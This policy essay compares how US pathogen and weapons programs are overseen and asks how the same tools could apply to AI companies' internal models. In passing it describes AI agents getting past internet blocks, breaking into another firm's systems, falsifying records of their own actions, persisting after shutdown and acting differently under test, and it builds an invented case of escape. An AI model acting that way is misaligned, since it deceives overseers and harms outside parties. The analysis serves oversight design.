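In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher who was not involved and later received a $5.8 million settlement. In August 2008 the Justice Department announced that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself the week before, so the case never went to trial.

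The scientific evidence centered on a flask that Ivins looked after. The spores in the letters contained a few unusual mutants, and the FBI looked for four of them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced every one to the flask. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but was weaker than the Justice Department had said, partly because the same mutations could have arisen separately in another culture. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the case, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, and the Justice Department stood by its conclusion.

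More than 100 people had been able to get material from the flask. Stock records could not have shown which of them took some, because a thief needs only a trace of bacteria and can grow the rest elsewhere. When the Fort Detrick laboratory counted its stocks in 2009, it also found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database. The FBI database check that Congress introduced after the attacks looks for things like criminal convictions. Ivins had none, and he kept his access under the new system for several years. If the Justice Department was right about him, colleagues who took his mental state seriously would have been a better safeguard than the FBI check.

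### Live anthrax in the mail

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to laboratories developing detectors and tests. In May 2015, a company in Maryland grew bacteria from one of these samples. Investigators found that Dugway had sent 575 shipments containing live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015, though nobody fell ill.

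Dead spores are exempt from the select agent rules, so the shipments needed no approval and recipients could handle them without the usual precautions. Safety depended on Dugway's test for surviving spores, which used only a small part of each batch and could miss spores that recovered later. As with the missiles at Minot, the people who handled the shipments later assumed that someone had already checked them.

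Inspectors regularly visited Dugway, a registered laboratory, but they had concentrated on the live organisms. The government also had no common standard for proving that a sample was dead. GAO reported in 2016 that the Select Agent Program knew of ten cases since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill an organism completely. GAO found 11 more that the program had missed.

### Biodefense projects that nobody outside could judge

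On September 4, 2001, two weeks before the first anthrax letters, The New York Times disclosed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, and used it to make harmless relatives of anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

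The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1975, allows work with dangerous organisms for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Government lawyers argued that all three projects were defensive. The argument is fairly strong for the anthrax strain, provided the quantities were small, but weaker for the bomblet. A separate clause bans equipment designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" and makes no exception for defensive research. The lawyers answered that a copy made for study has no hostile purpose. Critics replied that any country could say the same about a bomb.

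The convention has no inspectors who could have judged whether the projects were legal, and the United States had left them out of the biodefense declarations that member states exchange each year. In July 2001 it had also rejected a draft agreement that would have introduced inspections. The government running the projects was therefore left to judge their legality itself. Secrecy may have been justified, since a published study of how well a germ bomb works would help attackers. But a foreign government that learned of the projects would have had to guess their purpose, and might have started similar work.

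### Gaps that keep coming back

Most of the experiment rules apply only to people who take federal money. In October 2022 Boston University researchers described a hybrid of the original coronavirus strain and the Omicron variant. It killed 80% of infected mice, fewer than the original strain but far more than Omicron. University and city reviewers had approved the work. An NIH official told the news site STAT that the agency had learned of it from press reports. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to tell NIH. The coronavirus was also not among the 15 agents that the dual-use policy covered at the time.

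The 2026 policy narrows this gap. An institution that takes federal money for life science must now check all its research, however funded, and report any potentially dangerous work each year to its main federal funder. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The policy states that a complete ban would need an act of Congress.

Even the possession rules depend on laboratories to identify themselves. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. The building contained an unlicensed private laboratory with about 1,000 mice and many vials, some labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. Nobody has a full count of American high-containment laboratories, because those without select agents don't have to register with the program.

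Lists make it clear to researchers whether a rule applies, but adding a new threat can take years. The SARS virus caused an international outbreak in 2003 and infected laboratory workers in three places in Asia soon afterwards. It was not added to the select agent list until 2012, although the law requires a review of the list at least every two years. The 2026 policy avoids this delay by covering any harmful organism, but researchers then have to judge for themselves whether an experiment is dangerous enough for the policy to apply.

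Both systems also rely heavily on the judgment of people with a stake in the outcome. Under dual-use policy, the researcher who wants the grant makes the first assessment, and it is checked by colleagues at an institution that also wants the money. Scientists have defended this since the Fink report by arguing that few outsiders understand the experiments well enough. Each year, the new government panel may audit at most a quarter of the cases in which researchers say that their work raises no concern. GAO noted a similar conflict in the Select Agent Program in 2017, since CDC and the Agriculture Department run some of the laboratories that the program regulates, though they had taken steps to limit the conflict.

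Problems have also gone unnoticed for years. The Dugway shipments went undiscovered for 11 years. In July 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox dating from the 1950s, although only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, are allowed to hold the virus. Rules requiring quick reporting did not help in either case, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

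### What the rules cost researchers

Scientists have complained about the burden of both systems. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky experiments, thinks the 2026 policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research generally. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are so broad they will hamper the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

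The policy's wording gives some grounds for concern. It bans dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but a footnote to its definition says that the benefits for vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the harm. Researchers can't easily tell whether a promising vaccine would exempt an experiment. A wrong guess could cost their whole institution its federal life-science funding, so many will probably avoid any experiment that might be banned.

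The best evidence on how oversight burdens research concerns the older possession rules. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the law. The number of papers and authors grew, and institutions collaborated more, so the rules had not driven scientists out of the field as many had feared. But each million dollars of federal funding produced only a fifth to a half as many papers as before. Compliance costs probably explain part of that drop. Funding also rose very quickly after the anthrax letters, and sudden increases tend to go into buildings and equipment before they produce papers.

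Complying takes time partly because institutions must get changes to their registrations approved. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 such changes, about four for each registered institution, and more than half were revisions to descriptions of research. New applicants can wait years, and one of the seven institutions approved in 2024 had applied in 2019. The number of registered institutions has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew over the decade. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the organisms, which could mean that their research had changed or that they no longer thought the paperwork was worthwhile.

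## Which of these arrangements could work for AI companies?

Weapons programs and pathogen laboratories usually tell someone outside about dangerous work before it begins, but AI companies rarely have to. The table compares the main American rules as they stood in late 2026. It uses California's SB 53 for AI because that was the most specific law in force on internal use.

| | AI companies | Classified weapons programs | Dangerous biological research |
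|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers oversight | Training above 10^26 operations; most internal-use duties also need revenue above $500 million | Starting a special access program | Holding a listed organism or toxin, or planning a dangerous experiment at an institution that takes federal money |
| Who must know, and how soon | California's emergency office: risk summaries every three months or on another schedule, critical safety incidents within 15 days | The defense committees in Congress, 30 days before the start | Federal inspectors before the work starts, and immediately after any theft, loss or release |
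| Who checks technical claims | The company, and outsiders it invites | For nuclear warheads, a rival laboratory and sometimes academic advisers | Inspectors; for experiments, the institution and then a government panel |
| How staff screening works | The company decides | Background investigation, medical review and continuing observation for people who handle nuclear weapons | FBI check every three years, plus suitability reviews for the most dangerous agents |
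| What outsiders may see | Safety frameworks, system cards for released models, redacted risk reports | Very little, apart from reports on safety at nuclear sites | Most scientific results, and yearly totals of accidents |

Staff screening would be hard to copy. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) suggests security clearances for key staff at companies whose models matter to national security. But the United States normally clears only its own citizens, and *Under the Radar* (2026), from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. Requiring clearances for everyone would therefore exclude much of the workforce. It would be more practical to require them only for the few people who can copy weights or switch off monitoring.

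### Registering a model before staff use it

Registration works for pathogens partly because inspectors learn from it where to go and what they should find there. It misses people who don't register, such as the owners of the warehouse in Reedley, and it can't show that somebody has taken a trace of bacteria to grow elsewhere.

Unregistered owners are less of a worry in AI than in biology, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Theft is at least as hard to spot, because an employee who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and the register would still look correct.

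The bigger obstacle is how often models change. Suppose five companies each start using a new snapshot every week and keep four variants of it. They would file 1,040 registrations a year, slightly more than the 960 changes that the Select Agent Program approved in 2024. An office could receive that many forms, but if an examiner had to understand each one before staff could start work, the companies would spend most of their time waiting.

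Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities depend on its tools and computing power as well as the model. The America First Policy Institute prefers a trigger tied to the model, under which a company would have to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matched or beat the company's own best result on the government's classified tests of hacking skill.

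A company could combine these ideas by registering once, keeping an inventory of its internal models, and notifying the regulator when one sets a new record on hacking tests or gains significant new access. The access trigger matters because the test trigger would miss a model like OpenAI's research prototype if its persistence made it dangerous without raising its score.

A register could also simply record which models exist, without requiring developers to ask for permission. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would require it, the Ban Superintelligence Act. A new federal department would issue permits for advanced AI work and have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. A simple register would cost far less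 and would still solve the basic problem that a regulator can't ask about a model it has never heard of.

### Telling a few cleared officials in advance

The Pentagon's 30-day notice of a new special access program matters because the defense committees can refuse to fund it. An AI company doesn't need Congress's money, so the same notice would give lawmakers information without leverage.

Kwon and Casper list some substitutes, including fines that rise with a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal system, and a ban on releasing products until the company complies internally. The ban would worry OpenAI or Anthropic but have little effect on Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing on sale.

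A small group of legislators would also struggle to judge what they heard, though having their own staff, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did, would help. Even a well-staffed committee would depend on what the company's leaders knew, and leaders can know very little, as happened with the A-12 bomber. OpenAI's leaders, for example, could not have told Congress about a message board in June 2026 because they had not heard of it.

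A 30-day wait is also long in AI, because at the recent rate, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 19% in that time. If the wait had started when Anthropic was ready to give staff Mythos Preview, staff would have received it on March 26 instead of February 24. Anthropic could have avoided most of the delay by giving notice during training, when it first saw signs that the model would be unusually strong. A rule could encourage this by starting the wait at the first such sign.

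Even without a waiting period, early notice would help the government learn about internal models that it now discovers late, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview, or not at all. The America First Policy Institute points out that the export controls of June 2026 named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although some reports suggest that a successor finished training later that month. Foreign employees could have kept using the stronger model. The institute estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the public ones.

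AI also creates a conflict of interest that earlier notices mostly avoided, because their recipients, such as senators told about a stealth bomber, couldn't use the technology themselves. An intelligence agency told about a model that can break into most operating systems may want to use it. Under one of the institute's options, the National Security Agency (NSA) would get access as soon as such a model set a new record, and would then be overseeing a tool it also relied on.

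### Review by another laboratory

Los Alamos and Livermore can criticize each other's warheads frankly because the same government pays for both labs, and neither loses business when the other's weapon turns out to be sound. The one time they competed to design a replacement warhead, the contest left lasting resentment, and AI companies compete like that all the time. Anthropic would not let METR publish Anthropic's best evidence on how AI speeds up research, for fear of helping competitors, so it is very unlikely to share that evidence with OpenAI.

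Rivals can still do narrower checks. In a 2025 pilot exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment problems without having to reveal how they had trained their own. A rival could test an unreleased model in the same way, although the results would show the rival roughly how far ahead the model's developer was.

An independent laboratory would avoid most of the commercial conflict, and AI companies' private ownership need not prevent it from getting access. As Kwon and Casper point out, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, where they have real-time access to monitoring data. Drug companies, which are also private, give the Food and Drug Administration detailed plans before they begin trials on people.

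Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, would put something similar into AI companies. Government teams would test the models, and a standing group of examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect how each company works. The blueprint calls for both because they catch different failures. Testing can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners can discover that the company never ran the test.

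Finding enough examiners would be hard. METR's team inside Anthropic has six members. Teams of that size at five companies would need 30 specialists, and the companies would also like to hire those people. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in August 2026 that Congress give CAISI, the federal AI testing center, at least $84 million a year. Money would help, but new examiners would still need time to learn a company's systems.

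Examiners would also need to stay at the company, because a company that adopted a new model snapshot every week would go through about 60 in the 14 months or so that the yearly assessment of a nuclear warhead takes. Unlike a warhead, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so examiners would need records of its ordinary work as well as test results.

Agreement between the nuclear laboratories is persuasive partly because they have used different computer codes. METR, by contrast, had to read OpenAI's transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had carried out the attack. Reviewers who need AI to get through the records should use another developer's model where they can, and run it on the company's own machines so that the records stay there.

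### Reporting accidents and near misses

Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens have to report a needle prick even if nobody falls ill, and inspectors learn from these reports where exposures happen. By contrast, three of the four categories of incident that companies must report under SB 53 require death, injury or harm on a very large scale.

A near-miss rule for AI would need a trigger that staff can recognize without having to predict a catastrophe. One possible trigger is an agent getting past a technical limit that the company meant to enforce, such as a block on internet access. The messages and internet use that OpenAI's team noticed in late May 2026 would have qualified. A model that tries to escape because its test requires it to would not qualify, unless it also left the test environment.

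The volume of reports would be large, since OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were already sorting through tens of thousands of problematic episodes that autumn, including failed attempts and staged tests. A regulator could ask for a monthly count of minor cases and a prompt report only when an agent reached a system outside the test. A sudden rise in the monthly count might reveal a problem with a new model before anything serious happened.

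Quick reporting did not stop Dugway from mailing live anthrax for 11 years, because nobody there knew it was live. AI companies are better placed to find problems they missed at the time because they keep detailed logs. Anthropic could go back through its old transcripts once it knew what to look for, whereas Dugway could not retest a sample it had already shipped. Unlike bacteria, though, AI agents can falsify records of their own actions, as some of OpenAI's did, so the logs have to be stored where the agents can't change them.

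Someone also has to be able to follow up on companies' reports. In remarks published by the Institute for Law & AI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reports backed by a power to investigate. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This differs from a duty to report what models have done. OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking, but information about what they had done was not passed on.

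### An invented case over 120 days

The differences are clearer in an example with dates. A Californian company, large enough for all of SB 53's duties to apply, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it. Its next quarterly summary to the state is due on day 60.

Staff begin using the model on day 0. On day 30, agents running on it start designing experiments and changing the training code. On day 55, a monitor flags agents that have reached the internet through a software server, and the engineer on call decides the activity is harmless. On day 75, the agents break into another company's systems, though nobody is hurt. The developer realizes on day 80 that its own agents were responsible. On day 120, management decides never to release the model but keeps it for research.

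Each transferred rule needs a definite form:

- Registration: the company files before first use and again before giving the model a new kind of work.
- Advance notice: a few legislators and cleared officials hear about a new model or a new use 30 days beforehand.
- Resident reviewers: examiners from an independent laboratory work inside the company and read a sample of its alerts each week.
- Near-miss reports: the company has 72 hours to report any agent that gets past a technical limit.

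| Event | Today's rules | Registration | Advance notice | Resident reviewers | Near-miss reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: first internal use | Nobody | Regulator, before day 0 | Cleared group, 30 days earlier | Reviewers, before day 0 | Nobody |
| Day 30: automated research | Perhaps California, in the day 60 summary | Regulator, before day 30 | Cleared group, on day 0 | Reviewers, by day 30 | Nobody |
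| Day 55: ignored alert | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Reviewers, by day 62, if it is in their sample | Regulator, by day 58 |
| Day 75: outside intrusion | EU's AI Office by day 85, if EU law applies; California by day 95, if the attack counts as deception | Nobody | Nobody | Reviewers, by day 80 | Regulator, by day 83 |
| Day 120: no release | Nobody | Regulator, which keeps the model on its list | Nobody | Reviewers | Nobody |

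Under today's rules, the public might never learn that the model existed. The federal voluntary framework would not help, because its 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, and this model would not have one.

Only the near-miss rule and the resident reviewers offer a chance to act between the alert and the break-in. The near-miss rule gives the regulator 17 days, provided the company must report the alert whatever the engineer thinks of it. If the company only had to report what its staff considered serious, the regulator would hear nothing until day 83.

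The reviewers' chances depend on how much they read. If they read one alert in ten, they would probably miss the alert on day 55. But if the agents' activity set off another alert every day until the break-in, there would be 20 in all, and the reviewers would have about an 88% chance of reading at least one. They would do much worse against an agent that misbehaved only once.

Registration would help the investigation, though it looks useless on days 55 and 75. Hugging Face announced its break-in days before anyone knew whose model was responsible. An official with a list of the strongest internal models could have called the few companies on it on the first day and asked each to check its logs.

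The list would matter again after day 120. Once a company decides not to release a model, most of its reasons to describe the model disappear, but the weights are as dangerous as before. A laboratory stays registered for as long as it keeps the organism, and a similar rule would keep a model on the list until the company deleted every copy. OpenAI's experience suggests that the deletion needs checking, since the company found another active snapshot of its research model after it believed it had shut the model down.

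The case assumes that a monitor worked on day 55. If no monitor had worked, the near-miss rule would have failed as completely as the rules on pathogens did at Dugway, and the reviewers would have had to find the problem in the logs. Near-miss reporting is still the best of the four to introduce first, because it needs the fewest outside experts and doesn't delay anyone's work. An inventory of models would make those reports much more useful. Resident reviewers could catch more than either but will take years to train. Notifying a small group adds little unless the group has technical staff and somebody can act on what it learns.

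### What the 2025 proposals recommended

Two groups of researchers set out plans for internal models before the incidents of 2026. Stix and colleagues (2025) want safety frameworks to cover internal use, with tests for scheming and controls to contain it. Each company would have written policies on who may use a model and for what, a dedicated team to apply them, and a board to oversee the team. It would also share selected information with selected outsiders, including governments, and plan with governments for emergencies.

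Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, put more weight on theft and sabotage by foreign states. They recommend that AI companies learn from the strict security of nuclear and biological research, and that the US government gain more visibility into internal systems through wider evaluations and share threat intelligence with companies. Under the more specific plan in their essay for AI Frontiers, the government would require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. CAISI would test models earlier in development, and government teams would attack companies' defenses the way a foreign state might.

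They also suggest that security firms could use the new model before its release to fix software before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview a few months later.

The two plans complement each other. Disclosure to the government is of little use if nobody inside the company has gathered the facts, which was the problem at OpenAI in July 2026. An internal board answers to the same executives who want to use the model. Neither plan would have been enough without a rule about what staff must do when they receive a warning.

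Later proposals go further on automated research. The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint would require companies to file confidential figures on it every quarter and report any material change within four business days. In the invented case, the regulator would probably have heard about the new research agents within a week of day 30. In October, the group put forward a proposal devoted to such disclosures (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The blueprint has the same weakness as SB 53, a threshold of 10^26 operations that many strong models no longer reach, but it would require the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of ability.

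### Leaks and delay

Every outsider who learns about a model could leak what they know. This is a serious objection, because strangers used a contractor's credentials to get into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. A foreign spy who obtained a government list of the most capable unreleased models would also know exactly where to look.

The risk of a leak depends on what the company hands over. A company can give notice that a model exists, how it scored and what it may access without including weights or training methods. Examiners can read the sensitive records on the company's computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Companies also have security failures of their own. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a misconfigured system at Anthropic exposed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to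 publish it. Keeping the government uninformed would not have prevented either leak. If a foreign state stole an undisclosed model, the people defending American networks would face abilities they had never been able to study.

Delay is a stronger objection to rules on releasing models than to rules on using them internally. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that each week of delay to a release is expensive because a company earns back much of a model's enormous cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a rule delayed a model meant only for internal use, the company would lose research time but no sales.

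A 30-day hold would burden a company more than a near-miss report, especially if the hold applied only to companies that admitted to having a dangerous model. The Institute for Progress therefore wants any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries. It proposes setting thresholds in advance and giving companies that cross one an incentive to move people and chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work or useful products. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but their letter did not specify what pacing would involve.

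A common rule can also help companies that want to be careful. The strongest level of security is too expensive for any one company, according to AI Frontiers, and a company that pays for it may fall behind one that doesn't. If every American developer has to meet the same standard, none falls behind the others by meeting it. The rule wouldn't apply to foreign rivals, which is a reason to keep waiting periods short and to save them for models with large jumps in ability.

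### Capture by the companies

Companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and they can use that knowledge to shape the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills with international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while milder ones that matched what companies already did became law. That may reflect good judgment about what is practical, or the companies' influence.

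People also move between regulators and AI companies. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, now works at the California office that receives companies' reports, another works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. This is normal in a small field, and it gives the regulator expertise, but an official may be judging a former colleague or a future employer.

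The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint has several defenses against regulatory capture. Developers would contribute evidence, but the government would write the minimum standards, and no revision could lower the public's safety margins. If private inspectors eventually take over part of the work, each company would choose one and the government would assign another. The government would still do some examinations itself so it could tell when an inspector was being lenient. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

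Assigning the inspector is probably the most valuable of these, since METR worried about offending the companies because it depended on them for invitations. A regulator can still weaken without industry influence. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its power to issue formal recommendations because nobody filled its empty seats, so a new AI regulator would need rules that let its staff keep inspecting and publishing when leadership seats are empty.

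### Secret control by the government

The opposite fear is that oversight gives a government hidden power over AI. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* describes how this could happen without a formal ban. The NSA helps decide which models count as a security matter and sees them before anyone else. It can then delay a release just by taking longer over its tests. Once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders have no way to answer.

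Recent events support him. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) likewise reports that many details of the government's process are confidential. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would add a power to block models and would override state AI laws, which are among the few public rules now in place.

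This danger is greater for AI than it was for weapons. The government already owned the bombers and warheads, whereas secret oversight of AI could give it a general-purpose tool that private companies built. A small group of officials with exclusive access to a strong hacking model would also have something close to the advantage that Davidson and colleagues worry about in their work on coups.

Leicht expects security officials to get involved, and he accepts that the risks are real. He would spread authority among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators, and protect whistleblowers. He also likes the approach of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can demand evidence but doesn't regulate airlines. A similar investigator could publish what went wrong at an AI company without gaining control over its next model.

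Emergency powers need tighter limits. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint, only senior officials named in the law could order a company to halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court did not rule in time.

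Another safeguard could come from the weapons rules. When the Pentagon withholds details from Congress's committees, it still has to give them to senior members of both parties. Notices about internal models could also go to both parties, through a civilian office that has no use of its own for the models. An intelligence agency that wanted access to a model would have to make a separate request, and the office could publish the number of such requests each year without naming any model.
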